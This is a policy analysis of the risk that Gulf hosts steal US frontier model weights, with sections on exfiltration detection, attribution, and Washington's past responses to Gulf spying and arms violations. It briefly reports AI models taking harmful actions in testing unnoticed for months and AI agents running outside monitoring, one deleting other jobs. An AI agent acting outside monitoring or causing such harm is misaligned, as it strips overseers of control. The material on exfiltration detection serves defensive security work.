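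At four bits each, the 2.8 trillion weights of a model like Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, while a typical answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) expected the size of weights to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic takes advantage of this size by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a large transfer stands out and security staff can block it. When it announced these limits, it called them preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also requires two people to approve access to the weights.

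An American company would run the software at most of the planned Gulf sites and could use controls like these. Humain's own data centres have no American operator, so a developer that put its weights there would largely depend on a Saudi state company to tell it if something was wrong.

A data centre with customers has to send out a lot of data, and a thief who controlled a server might try to hide pieces of the weights in it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose running the same questions again on a separate, trusted machine and checking that the model would really have given those answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data to use. If S is the size of the weights, D the data the site sends out each day and f the share a thief can use without being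 noticed, getting the weights out takes

T = S / (f × D) days.

For a one-terabyte model at a site that sends out a terabyte a day, the check raises the time needed to copy out the weights from one day to more than 200. The 1.4-terabyte model would take at least 280 days. A stolen GPT-6 Astra might have stayed ahead of open models for about five and a half months, so free models would be at least as good by the time the thief finished.

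The check has to allow for harmless differences, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which sometimes makes the model pick another word. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a newer method that adds up weak evidence over many answers in a running score. The score starts at 1 and tends to grow only when mismatches are more common than normal. If the alarm is set to sound when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs. This holds only if normal mismatches at the site resemble those on the trusted machines used to set the score. The limit would be useful in Abu Dhabi, where a false alarm could lead an American company to wrongly accuse its landlord of theft.

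These methods are promising but at an early stage. The largest model that Rinberg and colleagues tested was about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and there is no public evidence that any Gulf site uses either method. The trusted machine would also have to be out of the host's reach. The simplest place to put it is the United States, but OpenAI sells Emirati customers a service that appeals to them because the model's computation stays in the UAE.

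A bigger gap is that traffic limits and checks on answers cover only the network. They would do little to help a company detect a copy carried out of a building whose doors the host controls. They also would not protect training methods, which are much smaller than weights and known to many researchers. According to a later RAND report, such knowledge is harder to protect than weights.

### How well the laboratories are defended

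RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Security level | What a system at this level could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
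| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world |

Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on security level 5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 in May 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, puts them broadly at level 3. That is some progress in a year, but level 3 is not meant to stop a state.

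Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the most recent assessment, says that the company's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, also excluded insiders compromised by a state. In the Gulf, those insiders could include guards and technicians whom the host government can legally order to help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including preventing theft.

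The UAE's hackers are probably less capable than China's, so a level 4 data centre in Texas might well keep them out. But RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A company that has reached level 4 at home therefore can't assume that the same equipment and rules will give it level 4 in Abu Dhabi.

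The strongest protections also have to go into the building and hardware from the start, because nobody can add them at short notice. If the American companies want level 5 protection at the Abu Dhabi campus, they need to settle most of the design now, while G42 is still building.

### How long it takes to find out

A site that can't stop a state from stealing model weights might still notice the theft, but the record is discouraging. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

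In September 2019 Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. From March 2020 the company's software updates contained a backdoor, which the Russians used to enter nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. The campaign came to light only in December 2020, after the security firm FireEye, which had also been hacked, investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. About three weeks later, American agencies said the hackers were probably Russian. In April 2021 the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

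Discovery therefore took 15 months, and formal attribution took four more. If a theft from a Gulf site followed the same timetable, the US government would name the thief 19 months after the weights were stolen, when the copy would have been out of date for a year. The comparison is imperfect because the Russians had to stay inside the networks to keep reading messages. A weight thief could leave after one intrusion, which would give defenders less time, but would have to move far more data at once.

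Two recent incidents at Anthropic reportedly went undetected for weeks or months, though neither involved stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key and used it to access the company's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. That same month, Anthropic's own models took harmful actions during testing, and this went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

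Anthropic's August report also describes AI agents that ran outside its monitoring on a sensitive group of computers. According to the blogger's account, staff found out because one agent deleted many other jobs. Staff would not notice a theft this way, because copying a file doesn't delete anything.

Companies could roughly estimate their detection rate by hiring people to stage thefts and counting how many their staff caught. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a joint agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, warns that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states, and suggests that governments run such tests using what they know from intelligence. A realistic test in Abu Dhabi would need American testers to act as if they controlled the building, which the Emirati government would have to allow.

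### Working out who did it

Washington has a better chance of tracing a theft that has been noticed than of noticing one in the first place. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government generally traces major cyber operations to their source and often identifies the specific group. After a hack, investigators can compare the attacker's tools and servers with those from earlier cases. A theft by people inside the building might leave little such evidence. Investigators would need entry records, camera footage and witnesses, and the host would control access to most of these. American investigators can work in the UAE only with its government's permission. The operator can help by sending its own security records to the United States as its systems create them, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi can change them later.

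China is the obvious alternative suspect. How much that confuses matters depends on the evidence, and a standard rule of probability shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the UAE did it ÷ how likely it is if China did).

Suppose investigators initially think China is three times as likely as the UAE to be the thief. They then find that the theft required help from guards at the site, which they judge twelve times as likely if the UAE was responsible than if China was. The odds are now four to one that the UAE did it, or 80 percent, with the remaining doubt reflecting the possibility that China bribed the guards. Even 80 percent might justify only a private warning. If the weights instead left over the internet in a way that either country could have managed, the odds don't change and China remains the main suspect. The numbers are invented, but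 they illustrate how a host country makes itself easier to identify when it uses its main advantage, access to the site.

Washington could learn about a theft from its spying on partners as well as from investigators at the site. In May 2017, shortly before the blockade of Qatar, hackers put false quotations from the country's emir on the website of its state news agency. In July, The Washington Post reported, citing American intelligence officials, that senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The officials were unsure whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. Ambassador Al Otaiba denied any Emirati role. American intelligence appears to have identified the government responsible within two months, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

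People who take part in a theft may also talk. Former American intelligence staff who had worked for an Emirati hacking unit, later part of DarkMatter, described it to Reuters in 2019. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study of how countries could check each other's compliance with AI treaties, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Gulf data centres employ many foreigners, who can go home and speak more freely than Emirati or Saudi officials. But they may not do so for years, and a theft involving only two or three trusted people would have few potential witnesses.

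### Recognising a copy from its behaviour

A company that missed the theft might still recognise its model in use. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong language model online, and people who tried it soon noticed that it behaved like models from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. RAND counts this as arguably one of two irreversible leaks of a model that was among the best of its time.

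Researchers have since tested this kind of recognition more carefully. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95 percent accuracy after as few as eight questions. A statistical test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, cited by Rinberg and colleagues, checks whether two services give the same spread of answers. It typically caught altered versions of a model about 77 percent of the time, using around ten answers to each question.

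Tests work even better if the operator shares the random numbers the model used to choose its words, though a thief would not share them. Rinberg and colleagues report that with those numbers, 300 tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to tell almost perfectly whether someone has compressed the model to four bits per weight.

None of these tests was tried on a stolen model that its new owner had trained further, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would work on one. The tests also require access to the suspect model. A public chatbot would provide that access, but OpenAI could not query a copy that a small intelligence unit ran on its own isolated machines.

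Resemblance between two models would not by itself prove that weights were stolen, because distillation through an ordinary paid account can produce a similar model without the original's weights. A UAE laboratory accused of using stolen weights could admit to distillation instead, which is a lesser offence.

The absence of a similar model is even weaker evidence that no theft took place. In 2024 a security official at an American laboratory reportedly dismissed the idea that China had stolen the lab's work, because no Chinese model resembled it. According to The Washington Times (2024), the consultants at Gladstone AI who heard this story were baffled that anyone expected a thief to show off what he had taken. A government that wanted a model for spying would have even less reason to reveal it.

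### Saying so in public

The US government may be confident that it knows who stole the weights and still be unable to convince anyone else. Gekker and colleagues note that publicly credible proof is harder to establish than a private judgement, which gives a government room to deny its role. The best evidence against an Emirati agency might be an intercepted call, and publishing it would reveal which phone was being monitored, so the agency could stop using it. Officials may also have political reasons to keep quiet, but they would face this problem even if they wanted to speak.

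Companies might also find it difficult to accuse a Gulf government of theft. In September 2026 Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That accusation was part of a report on misuse of Claude, which Anthropic can document from its own records. After a theft from a Gulf data centre, the developer might have far less evidence, and it might have to accuse a government whose investment fund is one of its shareholders.

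American securities rules may force a company to disclose part of what happened. Companies listed on a US stock exchange, such as Microsoft and Oracle, must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to an investor's decision. The attorney general can delay the notice if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The notice doesn't have to name a culprit, so the public could learn that someone had stolen a model from a Gulf site months before any official said who was responsible, and journalists and members of Congress would start asking.

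### Tying the weights to the hardware

Chip makers are trying to make it harder for whoever controls the building to steal the weights. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip first sends the developer a signed report on the software it is running, and the developer releases the key only if the report matches what it expects. This would suit Stargate UAE because it lets a developer run a model on someone else's hardware, and G42 probably owns the chips there.

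Major cloud and chip companies already sell this technology, and the leading laboratories want to use it. But Gekker and colleagues write that its makers did not design it to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states. Scher and Thiergart also doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. A host government would be especially hard to defend against because it could have physical access to the machines for years.

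Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed box. The box would accept questions, return answers, and erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a quicker option, a site specially designed for running models.

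| Protection | How mature it is | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale now; laboratories and cloud companies are bringing it into regular use | Not built for sustained attack by the most capable states |
| Level 5 data centre for running models | Engineers could build one with proven technology | Few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access |
| Secure weight module | A proposal, probably several years from production | Customers could still train an imitation on the model's answers |

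The level 5 data centre's limits make it a poor fit for a commercial campus serving customers across a region. It could suit a smaller site serving only an Emirati ministry, if the ministry accepted that its own officials could rarely enter the building.

A working secure weight module would make theft harder to carry out and to hide. If the weights existed only inside sealed boxes, a thief would have to remove or break into a box, and an inspector could look for the missing box or broken seal. The host government could still blame China, but it would have to explain how Chinese agents got past its guards.

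## Whether Washington would punish a Gulf partner

If American intelligence traced a theft of weights to an Emirati or Saudi agency, the president would have to decide how to respond. No president has faced that choice. But both governments have spied on Americans or alarmed American intelligence in the past dozen years, and both have reportedly broken arms agreements with Washington. A ruler in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would probably judge any American threat by the consequences his country faced for those episodes.

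### Spying that cost the spies more than the state

The closest Gulf precedent is Project Raven, an Emirati hacking programme that relied on former American intelligence employees. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) traces it to 2009, when the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore company, to help build its own version of the US National Security Agency. The State Department licensed the work on condition that CyberPoint did not target Americans. The programme first targeted members of the Islamic State, then foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. It reportedly picked up emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady.

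At the end of 2015 the UAE moved the work to DarkMatter, which offered CyberPoint's American managers higher pay to follow. CyberPoint warned them that they would need their own licence, but they did not apply for one. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Marc Baier, one of the managers, he took orders from the Emirati government, and his group collected data from thousands of targets around the world. Some of the computers it broke into were in the United States.

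Baier and two colleagues settled criminal charges in September 2021. They agreed to pay $1.68 million between them, cooperate with investigators and give up any security clearances, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*. They did not dispute the facts, and the Justice Department promised to drop the charges after three years if they complied. The State Department's *Administrative Debarment Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) also barred all three from taking part in arms exports until 2025. The department identified the UAE government as their customer but announced no penalty on it or on DarkMatter.

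Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, thought the settlement extraordinarily lenient and attributed this to weaknesses in the case. The men had done similar work under licence at CyberPoint, so prosecutors would have struggled to prove that they knew they were breaking the law. Many colleagues had done the same and faced no charges. The two lawyers expected prosecutors to be harsher next time towards Americans who sell such skills, but not towards the governments that buy them.

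DarkMatter still had to answer a civil suit from Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist. She alleges that it hacked her iPhone before Emirati security services detained her and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where she was tortured. In August 2025 a federal judge let her hacking claims go ahead, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents her.

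Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees ended much the same way, although prosecutors had stronger evidence and took one of the men to trial. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and $200,000 for information about critics of the government. The Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* describes the official as head of the private office of a royal who became defence minister and deputy crown prince in that period. That description fits Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

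Abouammo also had to forfeit $242,000. His co-defendant, whom the prosecutor called even more culpable, fled to Saudi Arabia. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned Abouammo's conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. The Court did not overturn his conviction for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Abouammo had left prison a year earlier. Washington announced no penalty on the Saudi government.

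In both cases prosecutors had somebody to charge, so they could show that they took the crime seriously without confronting the government behind it. A theft from a data centre in Abu Dhabi might involve only Emirati officers and foreign contractors who never enter the United States, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Washington would then have to choose between penalising the state and doing very little.

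### The Khashoggi killing

On 2 October 2018 a Saudi team of 15 killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi columnist for The Washington Post who lived in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The CIA soon concluded that the crown prince had approved the operation, which he denies. The US government did not publish its reasoning until February 2021, under a new president.

In *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021), ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, implicated the crown prince partly because the team included seven of his bodyguards. It also reasoned that he had held absolute control of the security services since 2017, so officials were very unlikely to have acted without his approval. American analysts might well reason the same way about stolen weights, so a ruler could be blamed for a model that a subordinate copied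 on his own initiative.

The United States penalized Saudis ranked below the crown prince for Jamal Khashoggi's killing, but President Biden decided against sanctioning the crown prince himself, according to Axios' *U.S. cracks down on Saudi officials following Khashoggi report* (2021). The Treasury sanctioned 17 people in November 2018 and later added the former deputy intelligence chief and a bodyguard unit, the Rapid Intervention Force, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions the Saudi Rapid Intervention Force*. The State Department also imposed visa bans on 76 Saudis, and a senior official said the aim was to recalibrate ties, "not a rupture", according to Israel Hayom's *US imposes sanctions, visa bans on 76 Saudis for Khashoggi's killing* (2021).

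In early 2021 Biden also stopped selling Saudi Arabia certain bombs and missiles for offensive use, citing the war in Yemen. Khashoggi's murder had already turned many in Congress against Riyadh. Biden lifted the ban in August 2024. He also avoided the crown prince until July 2022, when he flew to Jeddah during an oil price spike.

In November 2025 President Trump received the crown prince at the White House and, when a reporter raised Jamal Khashoggi's murder, answered that "things happen", according to Michigan Public's *Trump defends Saudi crown prince over question about killing of Khashoggi* (2025). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the visit also brought the defence agreement, a memorandum on AI, a sale of nearly 300 tanks and approval of future deliveries of F-35s, America's most advanced export fighter. Trump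 also said he would make Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025).

A ruler could take this as proof that Washington forgives even murder within seven years, but a shorter break could still set back an AI program. Biden kept his distance for about 18 months, and if Washington had withheld AI chips for that long, the kingdom would have missed at least one generation of them.

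### American weapons in Yemen

In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had passed American-made weapons to militias in Yemen, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda. A follow-up by CNN (2019) reported that the Saudi-led coalition denied this and called the idea "illogical". Both governments had agreed not to hand over such equipment without American permission, and the Pentagon said it had given none. An Emirati official told CNN that one militia with American armoured vehicles was under the UAE's direct supervision, so the vehicles were still in the coalition's "collective possession".

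Washington held up further deliveries to the UAE and sent investigators to both countries. CNN's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale* reports that the inquiry took over a year, and one source blamed Emirati delaying tactics. The State Department then told some congressional leaders that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made", although CNN had filmed the vehicles. In May 2020 the Pentagon approved the sale of up to 4,569 more armoured vehicles to the UAE for an estimated $556 million. One official said the message from the top was that Trump wanted the sale done.

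American law allows a far heavier response. A partner that substantially violates an arms agreement can lose further deliveries until the president certifies that the violation has stopped and won't recur. But the president or Congress must first find that a violation took place. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that officials rarely do. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations worldwide, while the State Department had reported three to Congress since 2019. Many of the rest were probably minor, since the list includes lost equipment and poor storage, but the State Department could not show that it had decided whether most of them met the legal test.

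In an earlier audit, from 2022, GAO similarly wrote that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated possible misuse of American weapons by Saudi Arabia or the UAE, which together had received at least $54.6 billion in military support. An administration that does not want to punish a partner can avoid doing so by never reaching a finding. It could do the same after a theft of weights, because the evidence would probably be incomplete and the host government could delay the investigators.

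### A Chinese port project and a stalled fighter sale

On the last day of Trump's first term, in January 2021, the UAE signed an agreement to buy 50 F-35s, part of a package worth about $23 billion. The Biden administration reviewed the deal and asked for assurances that China could not learn the jet's secrets through Huawei equipment in the Emirati phone network.

That spring American intelligence agencies noticed construction at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi, where a Chinese state shipping company runs a terminal. They suspected a secret military facility. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the work had stopped after American officials objected. In December Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati adviser, confirmed that his government had halted the work at Washington's request, although it did not consider the site military. In 2023 The Washington Post, citing leaked intelligence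 documents, reported that American officials had seen construction there again in late 2022.

No public evidence proves what the buildings were for, and Washington sanctioned nobody over them. The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021, complaining about the cost and American restrictions on how it could use the aircraft. It had ordered 80 French Rafale fighters the same month. Suspicions about China, including those about the port, very probably made Washington's terms stricter, but the UAE chose to walk away, so losing the jets was only partly a penalty. By September 2024, the UAE was a US Major Defense Partner.

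### Turkey and Israel

Turkey lost much more, although it belongs to NATO and its factories made parts for the F-35. It planned to buy about 100 of the jets. In July 2019 it received Russia's S-400 air defence system, despite repeated American warnings that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Within a week the White House expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme. American officials expected Turkish companies to lose more than $9 billion in future work, and estimated that moving production elsewhere would cost over $500 million.

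Washington took another 17 months to impose further penalties, even though a 2017 law required sanctions on countries that made major arms deals with Russia. In December 2020 the Trump administration barred Turkey's defence procurement agency from American export licences and sanctioned its head and three other officials. The United States kept its air base in Turkey even though Turkey did not give up the S-400s. In January 2024 Washington approved a $23 billion sale of older F-16 fighters and upgrades, just after Turkey had agreed to let Sweden into NATO.

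The Pollard case is a closer parallel to stealing weights. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, passed large numbers of secret documents to Israel in 1984 and 1985. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence in 1987 and served 30 years. Israel apologised, called the operation unauthorised and disbanded the unit that had run it. In 1998 it acknowledged that Pollard had been its agent. The United States kept giving Israel about $3 billion a year in aid and made it a major non-NATO ally in the same year that Pollard was sentenced.

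If caught with a stolen model, the Emirati government could follow Israel's example and blame an overzealous unit, dissolve it and hand over the stolen weights. But Israel had deep support in Congress, which neither Gulf monarchy can count on.

### What made the difference

| Case | Could the state still reverse the act? | Did a law require a penalty on the state? | Lasting loss to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
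| Project Raven | No | No | None announced |
| Twitter | No | No | None announced |
| Khashoggi | No | No | Some offensive weapons, until 2024 |
| Arms in Yemen | Partly | Only after a formal finding | Deliveries delayed by about a year |
| Khalifa port | Yes, and it paused the work | No | Possibly the F-35 |
| Turkey's S-400s | Yes, but it refused | Yes | The F-35, its factories' work and some export licences |
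| Pollard | No | No | None announced |

How shocking the act was does not explain much about Washington's response, since the United States punished Turkey more severely for buying a Russian air defence system than it punished Saudi Arabia for killing Khashoggi. Washington responded most severely when a partner openly kept doing something that endangered an American weapon. Expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme protected the aircraft even if Turkey kept the Russian system, whereas sanctions on the Saudi crown prince could not have undone the killing.

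Congress had also given the president less discretion over Turkey, and Turkey had announced its purchase, so US officials could not avoid a finding. Washington also had a suitable penalty available because it could withhold the jets it had not yet delivered.

A theft of weights has some of these features. The copy would remain dangerous for months, and moving other American models out of the country would protect them, much as expelling Turkey from the F-35 program protected the jet. Washington could also withhold chips that have not yet been delivered. But a Gulf government would deny the theft rather than defend it, and even if it promised to destroy the copy, nobody could verify that it had kept no other copies.

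The law would put only weak pressure on the president to impose a penalty. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, he must sanction foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a major theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. Weights that a developer keeps confidential would very probably count as trade secrets, and G42 could be sanctioned if it had helped steal them. But the sanctions apply only to those the president names in a report to Congress, and he can waive them in the national interest.

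### How much a few cases can prove

Five Gulf episodes with fairly mild endings cannot show that the next one will end mildly. If Washington punished such acts severely 30 percent of the time, five mild outcomes in a row would still occur about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The episodes were also not independent, since the same president settled the dispute over armed vehicles in Yemen and welcomed the crown prince back.

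A larger problem is that the cases include only things rulers chose to do. Rulers tend to avoid acts for which they expect severe punishment, so the list contains few of them. If fear of losing the F-35 had stopped a dozen governments from buying Russian missiles, no table of cases would show it. The list also misses quiet penalties, because an official who delays a licence over something in an intelligence report does not announce it.

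None of the Gulf cases involved a government taking one of an American industry's most valuable assets. The cases show that Washington has often let partners off lightly for spying and could do so again, but they don't give a reliable probability that it would.

### What punishment would cost the United States

American forces use Al Dhafra air base in the UAE and the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai, and their largest base in the region is in Qatar. Washington has needed these sites more since the war with Iran began. Just Security suggests that the administration loosened chip controls in July 2026 partly to reward a vocal supporter in that war. The UAE could respond to a penalty by limiting flights from Al Dhafra without closing it, which would hurt American commanders immediately. But limiting flights would also weaken the UAE's own defence, so the threat is not very convincing in wartime.

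Punishing a Gulf partner could cost American AI companies funding. The Emirati investor MGX has helped lead funding rounds for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a freeze on Emirati assets would prevent it from investing in the next one. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge in November 2025 from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, although Michigan Public found it unclear whether the crown prince meant the amount the kingdom would spend or the expected value of the investments. The president has presented such pledges as an achievement and would be reluctant to see them withdrawn.

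A Gulf government could respond to a penalty by keeping the American equipment it hosts. An American company can remotely erase its weights from a server in Abu Dhabi within minutes, but it needs Emirati cooperation to ship the server home. It would be safest to erase the models before announcing the penalty, but that would interrupt service to every customer who relied on those servers, including customers in the Emirati government who knew nothing of the theft.

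A halt to chip sales might cost the United States little. The full Emirati quota would fill about 1.4 gigawatts a year, which would bring American suppliers about $29 billion to $34 billion at CSIS's estimate of $20 billion to $24 billion a gigawatt. But in 2025, according to the article that LCRS Politica republished, every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find. As long as that remains true, Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers. The American companies that have planned around the Abu Dhabi campus would lose more than Nvidia would.

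### The president's family

Sheikh Tahnoun, whom Washington would most likely hold responsible for an Emirati theft, reportedly owns part of a business that the president's family founded. According to Just Security, he bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. He bought the stake before the Commerce Department approved the first large chip shipments to G42, in November 2025. World Liberty also issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, which MGX used to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance in 2025.

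The order of events does not prove that the stake secured access to the chips. Just Security writes only that the Trump family's financial ties may have contributed to the later decision to loosen controls. Trump has dismissed questions about his family's business in Saudi Arabia, saying he has "nothing to do" with the family business.

The stake could still affect what happened after a theft. Sanctions on Sheikh Tahnoun would freeze his property in the United States, and Americans would need permission to do business with him. The president would be imposing those sanctions on a partner in his relatives' company. If he did nothing, opponents would say that the money had bought his silence, and a Congress controlled by the other party could hold hearings about it. The stake therefore gives him more reason to respond quietly, but it would also make a quiet response more damaging if it leaked.

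Congress could not easily force Trump to act. In 2019 both chambers voted to block $8.1 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. An Emirati ruler might therefore feel safe until the next president takes office in January 2029. That president could still release evidence of an earlier theft, as happened with the Khashoggi assessment, which came out within weeks of a change of president.

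### Why stolen weights might be different

Project Raven's known victims were mostly activists, journalists and foreign officials, and Saudi Arabia's victims were its own critics. Unlike them, OpenAI or Microsoft could ask the American government to protect an industry, and some members of Congress might care far more about the leading American technology than they did about Twitter accounts. The developer might prefer to keep a theft secret, but its competitors would have no reason to help.

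Washington has recently shown that it can react strongly over AI. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from access to two Anthropic models, apparently because there was a way around one model's safeguards. An administration that did this to an American company might also act quickly if it learned that a foreign government held a complete copy of a frontier model.

Officials would also have to assume that the copy might reach China. Stolen weights, unlike a murder or a hacked phone, can be passed to another country, and Washington could not verify a promise that Beijing had not received them. CSIS described the stakes of trusting the UAE with advanced AI as possibly "nothing less than leadership of a new geopolitical order". Other governments that host American models would watch the response too. If the UAE kept its chips after a theft, they would learn that the penalty for copying weights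 was small.

However, the officials who approved the Gulf projects would have a reason to play down a theft, because announcing it would prove critics of the July 2026 rule right. A later administration would not be embarrassed by the theft and could blame it on its predecessor.

### The penalties available

| Penalty | Closest precedent | Main difficulty for Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest and a demand to destroy the copy | Khalifa port | Nobody can verify that the copy is gone |
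| Criminal charges against individuals | Project Raven, Twitter | Suspects may stay in the Gulf, and a trial could expose intelligence sources |
| Visa bans and asset freezes on officials or a security unit | Khashoggi | They hurt the state little unless they reach someone like Sheikh Tahnoun |
| Moving American models out of the country | None | American companies lose customers |
| Holding up arms deliveries | Yemen | The partner is weaker against Iran |
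| Letting G42's chip approval lapse in April 2027 | None | It does not affect ministries' own purchases |
| Sanctions on a state agency or company | Turkey | Business and investment in both countries suffer |
| Ending all AI chip exports to the country | The Gulf restrictions of 2023 | American projects there stop growing |

A president could combine several of these penalties, and would probably begin with the ones that require no public accusation. A private protest and a slow answer to G42's next application would let both sides pretend nothing had happened. Moving the models out would do more for security because it would prevent another theft.

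Sanctions on individuals look weak mainly because Washington has used them against people who rarely need to visit the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun regularly meets the heads of American technology companies and runs funds that invest in them. A visa ban and an asset freeze would disrupt his work more than a delay in tank deliveries would. But a president whose family has ties to him would find him the hardest person to sanction.

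Washington has already imposed a milder version of the heaviest penalty. In late 2023, according to the article republished by LCRS Politica, the Biden administration stopped exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf because of the region's links to China. It had not caught either government stealing anything. In response, Gulf leaders asked Washington to restore access to the chips, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment. The Gulf states did not close a US base or sell their American assets.

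In 2023, though, the Abu Dhabi campus had not even been planned. To cut off chips today, a president would have to rewrite the July rule and then justify to OpenAI and Oracle leaving the rest of their building empty.

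## Whether the Gulf could replace the United States with China

Gulf leaders did not turn to China when Washington stopped selling them advanced AI chips in 2023, but they might in future. China buys much of their oil and sells them phone networks, drones and cloud services. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have long hedged by keeping useful ties with a rival power as insurance against losing their main partner. If China could supply most of what the United States supplies, an American penalty for stealing model weights would hurt much less and be a weaker deterrent.

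### The UAE's partial break with China

Huawei provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2023). G42 also worked closely with BGI, a Chinese genetics company that minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee associate with China's military. American intelligence believed that Beijing was trying to use its relationship with G42 to access American technology and AI research, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which draws on a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation.

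In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Washington could trust G42 and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, with advanced AI. When US intelligence found possible problems with G42's links to China, Gannon reportedly hinted at them quietly so that the Emiratis could fix them. The Emiratis also learned through him what changes Washington expected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*.

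G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers that December. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in an interview quoted by Fortune. The company told CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft's staff reportedly saw Huawei equipment coming out of the buildings. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had pushed Huawei out.

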